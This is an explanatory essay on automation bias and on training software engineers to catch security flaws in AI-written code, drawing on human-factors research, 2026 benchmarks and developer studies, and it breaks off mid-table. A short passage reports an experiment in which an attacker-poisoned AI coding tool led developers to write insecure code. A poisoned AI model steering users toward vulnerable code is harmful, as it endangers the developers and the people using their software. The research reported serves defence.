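# Teaching engineering teams the risks of delegating security decisions to AI tools

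## What it means to delegate a security decision, and what automation bias is

Many software engineers now use AI coding assistants, which are tools based on a language model that suggest code as a developer types or write it on request. Some also use coding agents, which plan, edit files and run commands over many steps with little human input. The code these tools produce contains security decisions, which are choices that affect whether an attacker can misuse the program, such as how it stores a password or who may edit a record. A bad choice leaves a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Universities, employers and researchers have tried to teach engineers to notice these choices and check them before accepting the code, through secure-coding courses, practice on deliberately flawed code, review exercises and company programmes. The psychology behind this training comes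 from much older research on pilots and plant operators who worked with automatic systems, and its central concept is automation bias.

### A profile page that anyone can edit

Suppose a developer is building a website with user accounts and asks an AI coding assistant for an endpoint that lets users update their profile. (An endpoint is an address on the server that handles one kind of request from the browser.) The assistant returns this:

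```python
@app.post("/profile")
@login_required
def update_profile():
    data = request.get_json()
    user = User.query.get(data["user_id"])
    user.email = data["email"]
    db.session.commit()
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

The second line rejects requests from visitors who have not logged in. The function then reads the request body, the data sent by the browser, and looks up the account whose number appears there. That lookup is the flaw, because the sender controls everything in the body. Someone who owns account 41 can log in, change the number in the outgoing request to 42, and add a new email address. The server then overwrites the address on account 42. If the site emails its password-reset links, the sender can take over the account. A safe version differs by one line, which ignores the number in the body and takes the user's identity from the login session, the server's own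 record of who logged in.

The security decision here is which source of identity the server relies on. The developer's request did not mention it, so the model's output determined it, and the developer accepted the code, quite possibly without noticing there was a choice. Delegation can be deliberate, as when a developer asks which encryption mode to use and takes the answer. In the profile case it was unintentional, which is harder to train against because people cannot check a decision they do not know exists.

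The usual functional tests do not help much either. Such a test logs in as Alice, sends Alice's account number with a new address, and confirms that her address has changed. Both the flawed code and the safe code pass, because the account number in the request body matches the identity in the session. Only a test that logs in as Alice and sends Bob's number would tell them apart, and a developer who has not thought of the attack has no reason to write one.

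*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared web applications that a coding agent built from two versions of each prompt, one with an added section of security requirements. One requirement was to authorize access to each resource per user and deny it by default. Both versions of every application exposed the specified endpoints and carried out the specified user flows, so testing function alone could not have shown which one was built with the security requirements.

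### Automation bias and its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow a machine's wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or assume the system's judgement is better than their own. The report cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that how strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

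Researchers usually divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, repeats this division. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. The developer made one by putting the assistant's proposed profile endpoint into the product, even though the line that trusts the request body was visible on the screen.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because an automated system did not flag it. In a variation of the earlier example, the developer writes the same endpoint by hand and asks the assistant to check it for security problems. The reply mentions only a missing limit on the length of the email address, so the developer adds the limit and ships the code. The advice was correct, but the developer assumed the code had no other problems because the assistant mentioned none. Static analysis,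 which automatically checks source code for known kinds of flaw without running it, can mislead in the same way when it reports no warnings. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* also appears to be an omission error. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

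Complacency is a related term for slack monitoring of a system that has usually worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which earlier work had mostly treated as separate, and offered a single model of both based on attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The coding equivalent would be a developer who approves an agent's fortieth change of the day while fixing a different bug, because the previous thirty-nine were fine. The review found both problems in experts and novices. Training did not easily reduce either problem, although targeted training reduced one type of error or the other in some experiments.

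Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, studied the first failure after a run of correct performance. It ties incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Others count both errors as automation bias. For training, the label matters less than the skill needed to avoid each error. Avoiding a commission error requires an engineer to judge a proposal already on the screen, while avoiding an omission error requires searching for something nobody has pointed out. There is no reason to assume that practice at one improves the other.

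Overreliance is a broader term for the behaviour of accepting AI output that the person should have rejected or changed. Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its vocabulary for this in 1997. They called overreliance "misuse", and they called the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse", which false alarms commonly cause. They used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A company that hands code generation to an agent and leaves its engineers to review the output, without considering how they will do it, would be an example of abuse.

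Accepting a flaw from an AI assistant doesn't necessarily show automation bias. A developer who never learned that a sender can alter the request body might have written the vulnerable line unaided. That developer lacks knowledge, which an ordinary lesson on access control addresses. Another developer knows the attack and would catch it in a colleague's code, but accepts it here because the assistant wrote the line and the page worked. The same lesson would teach that developer nothing new. Both developers merge the same line, so a study that counts only vulnerabilities in finished code cannot separate automation bias from missing knowledge.

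### Trust that fits the tool

Making engineers trust AI tools less may not stop them relying on the tools too much because, as Lee and See's review explains, reliance depends on more than trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, and whether trust leads to it depends on the person's intentions and on circumstances, including workload, self-confidence and the time available. A developer who distrusts an assistant may still accept its code at six o'clock on the day of a release, and one who trusts it may still check the code because the company requires a second reviewer. Answers to a questionnaire on trust are therefore weak evidence of what developers do with a tool's code.

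Lee and See recommend appropriate trust, which centers on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trusting a tool beyond its capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while trusting it too little is distrust and leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and put their benefits at risk. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's reliability on the task at hand.

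Whether it can do so depends on two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a developer trusts a much more capable assistant only slightly more than a weaker one. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A developer with high functional specificity might accept the layout of a form at a glance but read an access check line by line. High temporal specificity would make the same developer more careful when the assistant moves to an unfamiliar part of the code. Functional specificity seems to be uncommon. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preventive to Reactive* that 15 professional engineers gave similar trust to routine template code and security-critical code.

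Part of the reason may be the evidence developers get. Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. Developers see the assistant's performance every day, but nearly all they see is whether the code works, such as whether the page loads and the tests pass. The profile endpoint would count as another success for the assistant until somebody exploited it. A developer who relies on that record can correctly expect the assistant's code to run and still badly misjudge whether it is safe.

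General suspicion is also a poor substitute. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation unexpectedly detected more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant (53.4%, against 18.7% for low scorers). Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, a possibility still to be investigated. One laboratory result on a monitoring task doesn't establish how programmers behave, but it is a reason to be wary of any course that measures success by whether participants leave more worried about AI.

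### Bainbridge's ironies

The people described so far can check the machine but fail to. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked whether automation leaves people able to check at all. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

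Taking over from automation is harder than the operator's old job. Operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average, but automation has removed the daily work that maintained their skill. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and the knowledge needed to devise a new strategy develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory could fill the gap, because without practical exercises people will probably not understand much of it and will not remember much.

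Watching is no easier, because vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Managers also create a logical difficulty when they install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

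Bainbridge also saw a problem that the first years of automation would hide. Former manual operators were supervising the new systems, which were "riding on their skills", but later generations of operators would not have those skills. Bainbridge concluded that perhaps the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. Operators who handle frequent alarms get practice in their daily work, but they get less of it as the system improves.

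Applied to programming, the argument is that an engineer who once wrote access checks every week now only reads them, and only when something prompts a closer look. If the assistant gets most of them right, the engineer sees few failures and gets little practice at recognising them. A junior engineer who has always worked with an assistant may never have developed the skill that the senior engineer is losing. On this reasoning, better tools increase the need for training, as long as the employer still relies on a person to catch their mistakes.

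The analogy is limited because code doesn't change during review and the reviewer can spend an hour on it, whereas some of Bainbridge's operators had seconds. The paper's points about reaction speed and keeping track of a plant's current state therefore apply poorly to code review. Its points about unpractised knowledge and dull monitoring apply better, but they remain predictions until studies of programmers confirm them.

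Bainbridge's advice on training has lasted well. She recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. She also recommends teaching general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She warns against expecting written procedures to cover everything, and finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The same objection applies to security checklists for AI-written code.

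### Training, tool changes and automatic checks

Parasuraman and Riley hoped that understanding misuse and disuse would lead to better system design, effective training, and sensible policies. In software security, people often conflate training the engineer, changing the tool, and adding an automatic check, but these remedies work on different things. The profile endpoint shows how they differ.

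Training aims to change what the engineer does. An engineer who has learned to check where each endpoint gets the user's identity will reject the flawed line, or will tell the assistant from the start to take the identity from the session. If the training works, the engineer will keep the habit on later projects and with other assistants.

A change to the tool alters what the engineer receives or how they receive it. The vendor can make the assistant take identity from the session by default, or the company can attach standing security requirements to every request, much like the added section in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*. The endpoint may then be safe even though the developer has learned nothing. Some tool changes work by affecting how the person thinks. A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own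 answer first, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such steps reduce overreliance. On-screen warnings are similar. They look like teaching, but to find out whether they have taught anything, a team can remove them and see whether the careful behaviour continues.

An automatic check tests the result without changing how the engineer or the assistant works. A test that logs in as one user, tries to edit another's profile, and blocks the release if the edit succeeds would stop the flawed endpoint every time. Bainbridge preferred to check the effects of actions, except where the sequence of operations matters, because such checks assume nothing about how a person does the task. Similarly, this test catches the flaw however the code is written. But somebody first has to know that the rule exists and write the test for it. Checks also create a new opportunity for omission errors, because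 an engineer can rely on a clean report just as they relied on the assistant. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that audits code also relies too heavily on the assurances of a static-analysis tool.

The main subject here is training, and the other two remedies are discussed where a study compares them with it. The distinction matters because a firm that runs a course, installs a scanner and switches on safer defaults in the same quarter may well see fewer vulnerabilities, but it can't tell whether the course helped.

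## How developers handle security when an AI tool writes the code

Current AI models often get security decisions wrong, which leaves engineers with many mistakes to catch. In tests published in 2026, the best models wrote code that was both working and secure on between a quarter and three quarters of tasks, depending largely on how hard the tasks were. Developers seldom mention security when they ask for code, and many do not notice when the code they get is insecure.

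### How often current models write insecure code

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, tests language models on programming tasks that can be completed securely or insecurely. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), its July announcement of the latest results, reports that the average model passed the security test 56% of the time and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68%. The prompts did not mention security, and Veracode tested the models without the extra tooling and human review that a real project might add. The average covers more than 100 models tested since the programme began, so older models pull it down. But the newest batch looks no better, with six of its 11 models scoring between 50% and 53%.

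AI models' success at writing secure code varies widely by type of flaw. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's input runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, in which it forges entries in the system's records. A developer who has seen an assistant write safe database queries for months would be wrong to expect the same reliability on web pages.

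Veracode benefits commercially when customers worry about AI code, and its announcement recommends several of its own products. University researchers also find a large gap between working code and secure code, but their results do not fit Veracode's claim that progress has stalled. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families by running an attack against each generated program. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first release, though no family closed the gap between the two. The newest proprietary models also did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer errors, so an upgrade can bring back a flaw that a team had stopped seeing.

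Results for the strongest models of October 2026 support the same conclusion. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) contains 392 tasks that involve writing the server side of an application. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the leading closed models wrote working and secure code for 56% to 59% of these tasks, and the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did so for 40% to 52%. Across the 13 models compared, those that were better at programming also wrote more secure code.

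Harder tests give much lower figures. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the code around each vulnerability and had the agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. The agents' code worked on 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. Every task came from a place where a human programmer had already made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured the hardest cases, so the result does not mean that three quarters of everyday AI code is insecure. Alibaba's Qwen team helped to build the benchmark and used its own model to write the tests; that model finished in the middle of the field. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. A rule about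 who may edit whose profile is such a policy, so this finding applies directly to the profile endpoint described earlier.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents asked to write server code wrote less secure code when the neighbouring code was insecure, and more secure code when it was secure. A team whose existing code has security flaws can therefore expect an agent to add more flaws than the benchmarks suggest.

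These rates change how the older automation research applies. The operators Bainbridge described lost attention because failures were rare. Developers who use a current assistant for security-relevant code encounter security failures often, but they get little warning because the code usually works.

### The first experiments with developers

Developers may reject or repair the code a model writes, so the model's failure rate doesn't show how many flaws reach the finished program. The first experiments on this question had conflicting results and used assistants that are now several generations old. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) summarise four of these experiments in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*.

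Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote less secure code than those who worked without it and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This combination made the study a standard reference, since it implies that the developers who most need to check their code are the least likely to think they need to. Participants with security experience were less inclined to trust the assistant's output and copy it.

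Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) found much less harm. They had 58 students program a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can become vulnerabilities, and analysed the code by hand. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* that the students with Codex wrote more correct code than those without it, and that their rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2024) found a benefit when they had 25 students and professionals write a sign-in function and a transaction function in C. Solutions to the harder problem were more secure when participants had access to GitHub Copilot, but access made no difference on the easier one.

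Oh and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker poisons an AI coding tool, corrupting it so that it suggests insecure code. In a laboratory experiment with 30 professional developers, those who used a poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. In an accompanying survey of 238 developers, many used AI tools frequently but could overlook the risk of poisoning. The experiment shows that professionals will accept bad suggestions, but it doesn't measure how much damage an ordinary assistant does, because the researchers made the suggestions bad on purpose.

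### Two experiments from 2026

Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through the hiring site Freelancer and studied how they used security APIs, the library functions for jobs such as encryption and login. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot (running on GPT-4o) and one without AI tools. The simpler task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be evaluated for security as well as function.

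Copilot helped developers get the code working but made no significant difference to security. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers finished a working program with it, against 10 of 22 without, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. None of the solutions that worked or nearly worked was fully secure, with or without Copilot. No developer checked that the server's name matched the name on its certificate, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could pose as the server. Nobody used PKCE either, a standard OAuth safeguard against stolen authorization codes. But only three of the 44 developers accepted certificates without validating them, because the Java library validates them by default.

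Developers also made these mistakes without an assistant, so automation bias can't be the main explanation. Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review of the OAuth code, received sensible advice about storing credentials, and ended the task without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed that flaw when the developer then asked it to double-check the security.

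The researchers added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved chats to see what participants who hadn't asked for one had missed. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption protocols and 42% of the missing name checks. On the OAuth task, it recommended protecting stored secrets but never mentioned PKCE. A vague request for security therefore helps fix some flaws, but others need someone who knows what to ask for.

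Developers acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments across both tasks and both conditions. Three of those 11 came from developers who had used Copilot, but the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant.

Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers from the hiring site Upwork, who had between one and 40 years of experience. They built part of a Python web application in which users register, log in, and manage a list of links. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers asked all three groups to pay attention to security. Two reviewers scored each of the 138 working submissions from 0 to 5, with one point for each common flaw it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini, and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the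 differences were not statistically significant.

The results for each flaw tell more than the averages. This table gives the percentage of working submissions that contained it.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4 | 17.1 | 20 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| Improper input validation | 83 | 90 | 78 |
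| Cross-site request forgery | 96 | 93 | 96 |

Gemini users did better on password storage and SQL injection, which resemble the areas where Veracode found models strongest. They gained little or nothing on cross-site scripting, where Veracode found models weak. This pattern is consistent with developers mostly keeping what the model gave them, good or bad, though Jost and colleagues could not see the prompts or the editing. Nearly everyone failed to protect against cross-site request forgery, and only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it. In this attack, a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended.

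Participants with more years of programming experience tended to write more secure code, but the correlation was weak (0.2). The paper gives two figures for how much a standard step up in experience multiplies the odds of passing a security check, 1.43 in the text and 1.23 in the regression table. Security experience did not help significantly. Participants who claimed some averaged 1.95, and those who claimed none averaged 2.20. Jost and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason, but the difference could also be chance. The category was also broad, including anyone who had taken a security course or worked on security in their spare time.

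### Why some studies find no harm

An experiment that finds no harm shows only that developers with the assistant did about as badly as developers without it. The comparison groups in both 2026 experiments could search the web. Jost and colleagues cite a study by Acar and colleagues in which developers who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. If developers without the assistant copy insecure answers from a forum, an assistant that copies similar answers will look harmless.

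Perry's participants used a Codex model, and the Gemini group had tools several years newer, so better assistants may explain some of the difference between a harmful result and a neutral one. We can't measure how much from these studies, because the tasks, languages and participants also changed. For example, writing a linked list in C mostly tests memory handling, while building a login system tests whether the developer thinks about attackers at all.

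The results also depend on how a study scores security. Mousavi and colleagues found no fully secure solution in either condition, but a standard that strict would miss an improvement from six mistakes to four. They also counted individual mistakes and found only slight reductions with Copilot. Jost and colleagues used a score that can register partial progress. The paid-Gemini group did better on it, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons). They had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

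Both 2026 studies assessed security only in code that worked or nearly worked. Copilot doubled the number of developers who finished the OAuth task, so the assisted group probably included people who would otherwise have dropped out of the comparison. The number of insecure programs can double while the rate per program stays level, and the number is more worrying for an employer than the rate.

### What developers say and what they ask for

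Finished code gives little evidence of what developers were thinking. In a study published at the 2026 Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about their security habits and use of AI. They then watched 14 of them do a programming task while thinking aloud. The engineers used Gemini CLI, a terminal-based coding agent, with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They could build an endpoint for updating a user's profile, set up a new server project, or debug an upload function that sometimes put one user's files in another user's folder. The task descriptions contained no security requirements.

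In the interviews, most participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Some described the assistant as a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Yet none of the 14 put a security requirement in their first prompt, including people who had just explained the relevant vulnerabilities to the interviewer. Bappy and colleagues use the term "prompting gap" for developers' omission of security requirements they know from their prompts. The engineers expected to deal with security when they reviewed the code.

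According to the paper's abstract, main findings and discussion, none of the 14 participants included security considerations in their initial prompts. One passage contradicts this by putting the number who left them out at 12. That figure may have been confused with the number of participants who failed to catch an unstated flaw, also 12.

Two of the 14 participants caught a security problem. An engineer with about two years' experience was building the profile endpoint and saw at once that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request body, the flaw in the example at the start. Another engineer, on the debugging task, fixed the bug and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding, and he admitted he had not thought of them. He had told the interviewer that he usually learns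 of a problem when somebody files a ticket. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with output that still had vulnerabilities. One of them said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job.

The interview came first and should have put security in everyone's mind, which makes its absence from the prompts more striking. The choice of tasks weakens this evidence somewhat. Three participants did only the project setup, whose one endpoint reports whether the server is running, and a sensible first prompt for that might not mention security anyway. In the profile task, the specification had the browser send the user's account number, so a developer who followed it exactly, with or without AI, could easily have introduced the flaw.

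Bappy and colleagues also found no link between security performance and whether an engineer started work before, during or after the spread of language-model tools. The two participants who caught flaws had started in different periods, but two successes are too few for any pattern to emerge. All the participants had between one and five years' experience, so the results don't cover senior engineers, and they don't contradict the small benefit of experience that Jost and colleagues found over a much wider range.

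### Is the problem structural?

Bappy and colleagues conclude that the shift of security from writing code to reviewing it is "not primarily a knowledge problem or a carelessness problem". They blame the way companies design and adopt AI assistants. The developer describes what the code should do and the tool returns code that does it, so security gets attention only if the developer raises it. If this explanation is right, courses on vulnerabilities would do little, and firms should spend that money on changing the tools.

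The best evidence for this view is that some engineers named a vulnerability in the interview and left it out of the prompt minutes later, so they had some of the knowledge. A controlled experiment that the paper cites also supports the view, because small changes at the moment of coding, such as warnings, reduced insecure code.

But the study did not compare different tool designs or include a group working without AI, so it can't show that the assistant's design causes the gap. Before these tools existed, developers already neglected security they understood. Jost and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 20 students wrote code to store passwords, and those who understood the security concepts did not always produce a secure solution. An assistant may widen this gap because programmers no longer think about the access check as they type it. To show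 that, researchers would have to watch comparable developers write the same endpoint by hand.

The paper also gives knowledge more weight in explaining the two successes than in its conclusion. It attributes them to "specific security knowledge applied at the right moment", and warns that people without such knowledge will accept whatever works. One participant said he knew SQL injection existed but would not know how to test for it. Naming a type of attack takes little knowledge, and the interview did not test whether participants could recognise the attack in code. Some participants who seemed to forget what they knew may therefore never have known it well enough to use it.

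Mousavi's results are further evidence that developers' knowledge matters. The developers knew that the researchers would judge security, yet none of them added PKCE, with or without Copilot. A redesigned assistant could have added it for them, which supports changing the tools but doesn't show that the tool caused their ignorance of PKCE. The structural explanation fits part of what Bappy and colleagues saw, but a study of 14 people without a comparison group can't support the claim that knowledge is secondary.

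### Four causes and the training that could reach them

The same insecure line of code can reach production because the developer lacked the security knowledge, did not think to apply it, was overconfident in the code, or had no time to check it. Training addresses these causes in different ways, and studies so far have rarely measured them separately.

Missing knowledge is the easiest problem to address. A developer who has never heard of cross-site request forgery won't ask for protection against it or notice in review that the protection is missing. One of the free-Gemini users said they did not know enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure. Ordinary teaching can fix this if it covers the right material. A course that spends most of its hours on password hashing and SQL injection concentrates on flaws that assistants now avoid fairly often. The 2026 results suggest giving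 more time to cross-site scripting, request forgery, log injection, and rules about who may do what, which someone has to state because the model can't infer them.

Engineers who know about a security flaw but don't think of it when they write a request need practice at recalling it rather than another lecture. For example, an instructor could have them write down, before every prompt that touches user data, who is allowed to perform the action and which values an outsider controls. After enough varied tasks, writing a request might bring these questions to mind. The engineer who asked the agent about remaining concerns had a similar habit, although he applied it after the code was written. A standing instruction in the tool can supply part of the reminder. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a generic instruction to follow security best practices substantially improved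 the server code that agents wrote from scratch.

Developers were overconfident in most of these studies. Participants in the Gemini experiment rated the security of their own solutions at 5.2 to 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, but their code avoided about two of the five flaws. Two users of the paid version trusted it more because it was paid. Warning developers that AI code can be insecure probably achieves little, since most of those interviewed already said it can be. Feedback on their own decisions is more likely to help. An engineer could approve or reject a piece of code, record how sure they are, and then watch someone exploit what they approved. The feedback has to identify the flaw, because an observer can't easily tell overconfidence from ignorance, and a developer who learns only that their score was low won't know what to look for next time.

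The evidence on pressure to ship is the weakest because it comes from interviews. One of Bappy's participants said that executives push AI adoption without understanding the vulnerabilities it brings, and another said that nothing else matters until a feature works. None of these experiments compared developers under tight and loose deadlines. Participants who missed flaws in a one-hour research session may have been saving effort on code that nobody would use, rather than responding to deadline pressure. If time is the obstacle, training could include the managers who set deadlines and give engineers practice in delaying a release when an access rule hasn't been checked, but engineers would still need employers who allow time for the check.

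## How to tell whether training has changed behaviour

An employer that pays for a course on AI-written code will want to know whether its engineers now treat that code differently. Much of the evidence it is likely to get won't show this, because engineers can enjoy a course, pass its test, and go back to approving endpoints that accept the request body without checking it. Measures of training are stronger the closer they come to behaviour at work. From weakest to strongest, they are what engineers say, what they know, what flaws they find when told to look, what flaws they find without being told, and what ends up in the product. Vulnerabilities in the product matter most, but they are very hard to count.

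### From feedback forms to shipped code

Satisfaction scores show whether people liked the course, not whether their behaviour changed. Questions about trust in AI are little better as evidence, since Bappy's engineers voiced caution and still left security out of their prompts. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on people who received advice from AI, and argue that measures of trust don't reveal whether people rely on the advice when they should. A course also creates demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the organisers want, and two hours on the dangers of AI code makes the wanted answer about trust obvious.

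Quiz scores are a useful measure of knowledge, but they don't show whether an engineer would suspect a problem with an endpoint without being asked what is wrong with it. A test at the end of a course also probably measures knowledge at its peak. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues cite studies of security-awareness courses in which quiz scores rose after training and fell back to their old level within four or five months. In another study, the gain had disappeared after one month.

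Asking reviewers to find flaws planted in code is closer to the job, but the result depends heavily on what they are told. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers a 160-line Java change with two planted flaws. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak. Of the 33 reviewers whose instructions didn't mention security, 3% found the logging flaw and 21% found the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 whose instructions asked for a security review, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the MD5 flaw.

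Nobody had taught the second group anything beyond a definition of a vulnerability. Suppose a company tests its engineers with "please review this code" before a security course and again straight after it. The second time, the engineers will know to look for security flaws even though the wording doesn't mention them, so scores could double without anyone having learned to recognise a flaw.

Researchers learn more about everyday behaviour if they conceal what they are looking for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) told 146 participants only that the study was about better code review. They planted an ordinary bug beside the vulnerability, to check whether people who missed the vulnerability were making any effort. They then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let them look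 again. Some found it this time, so they had needed only the reminder, but sixty still missed it. Someone evaluating a course could use the same two steps to find out whether it had improved attention or knowledge.

Both experiments recruited volunteers online, so their participants were self-selected. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed may well care more about code review than most. The problem is worse inside a company if attendance is optional, because any difference between engineers who took the course and those who didn't will include the effect of the interest that made people sign up.

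The employer's goal is to reduce vulnerabilities in shipped code, but companies usually count them with scanners, which miss many. In *SecDrift* (2026), two researchers read 90 AI-written programs from six categories and judged 24 of the programs vulnerable. Two static-analysis tools had reported nothing in any of the 90.

The number of findings also depends on the programming language and the scanning tool. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, scanned 400 web applications built by coding agents. Static tools reported about seven findings per application in Python and Node.js, but 0.6 in PHP. For PHP, the tools did not check third-party packages, and the main analyser found almost nothing. Applications built to explicit security requirements had more high-severity warnings about third-party packages because the agents had installed roughly twice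 as many, but high-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. A team that learns to use a proper login library instead of writing its own could therefore look worse on the company dashboard.

Shipped code is good evidence of whether training changed behaviour only when people audit it by hand and compare trained teams with untrained ones. For most employers, a better test is to plant flaws in code and see whether engineers find them without being told to look.

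### Rejecting more code is not judging it better

Counting the flaws people catch has a weakness at every level of the ranking, because an engineer who rejects everything the assistant proposes will catch every flaw. *Less is More*, for instance, gives detection rates for the two seeded flaws but not how often reviewers objected to sound code, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

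Signal detection theory is a statistical method that can measure how well an engineer tells insecure suggestions from secure ones, separately from how readily they reject suggestions in general. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of insecure suggestions that the engineer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of secure suggestions that the engineer rejects.

The theory assumes that every suggestion causes some degree of unease. Secure suggestions cause less on average and insecure ones more, and both vary around their averages in bell curves of equal width. The engineer rejects any suggestion whose unease passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve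 that lies below x, then:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Let z be the reverse of Φ, so that it turns a proportion back into a position on the curve; z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives the usual formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d' of zero means the engineer can't tell secure from insecure code. A positive c means the engineer is reluctant to reject code, and a negative c means they are inclined to reject it.

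In an invented test of 100 suggestions, 40 are insecure. Before training, engineers reject 8 of the insecure suggestions and 6 of the secure ones, so H is 0.20 and F is 0.10. That makes d' equal to −0.84 − (−1.28), or 0.44. Two groups of these engineers then take different courses.

| | Insecure rejected (of 40) | Secure rejected (of 60) | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
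| After course A | 20 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
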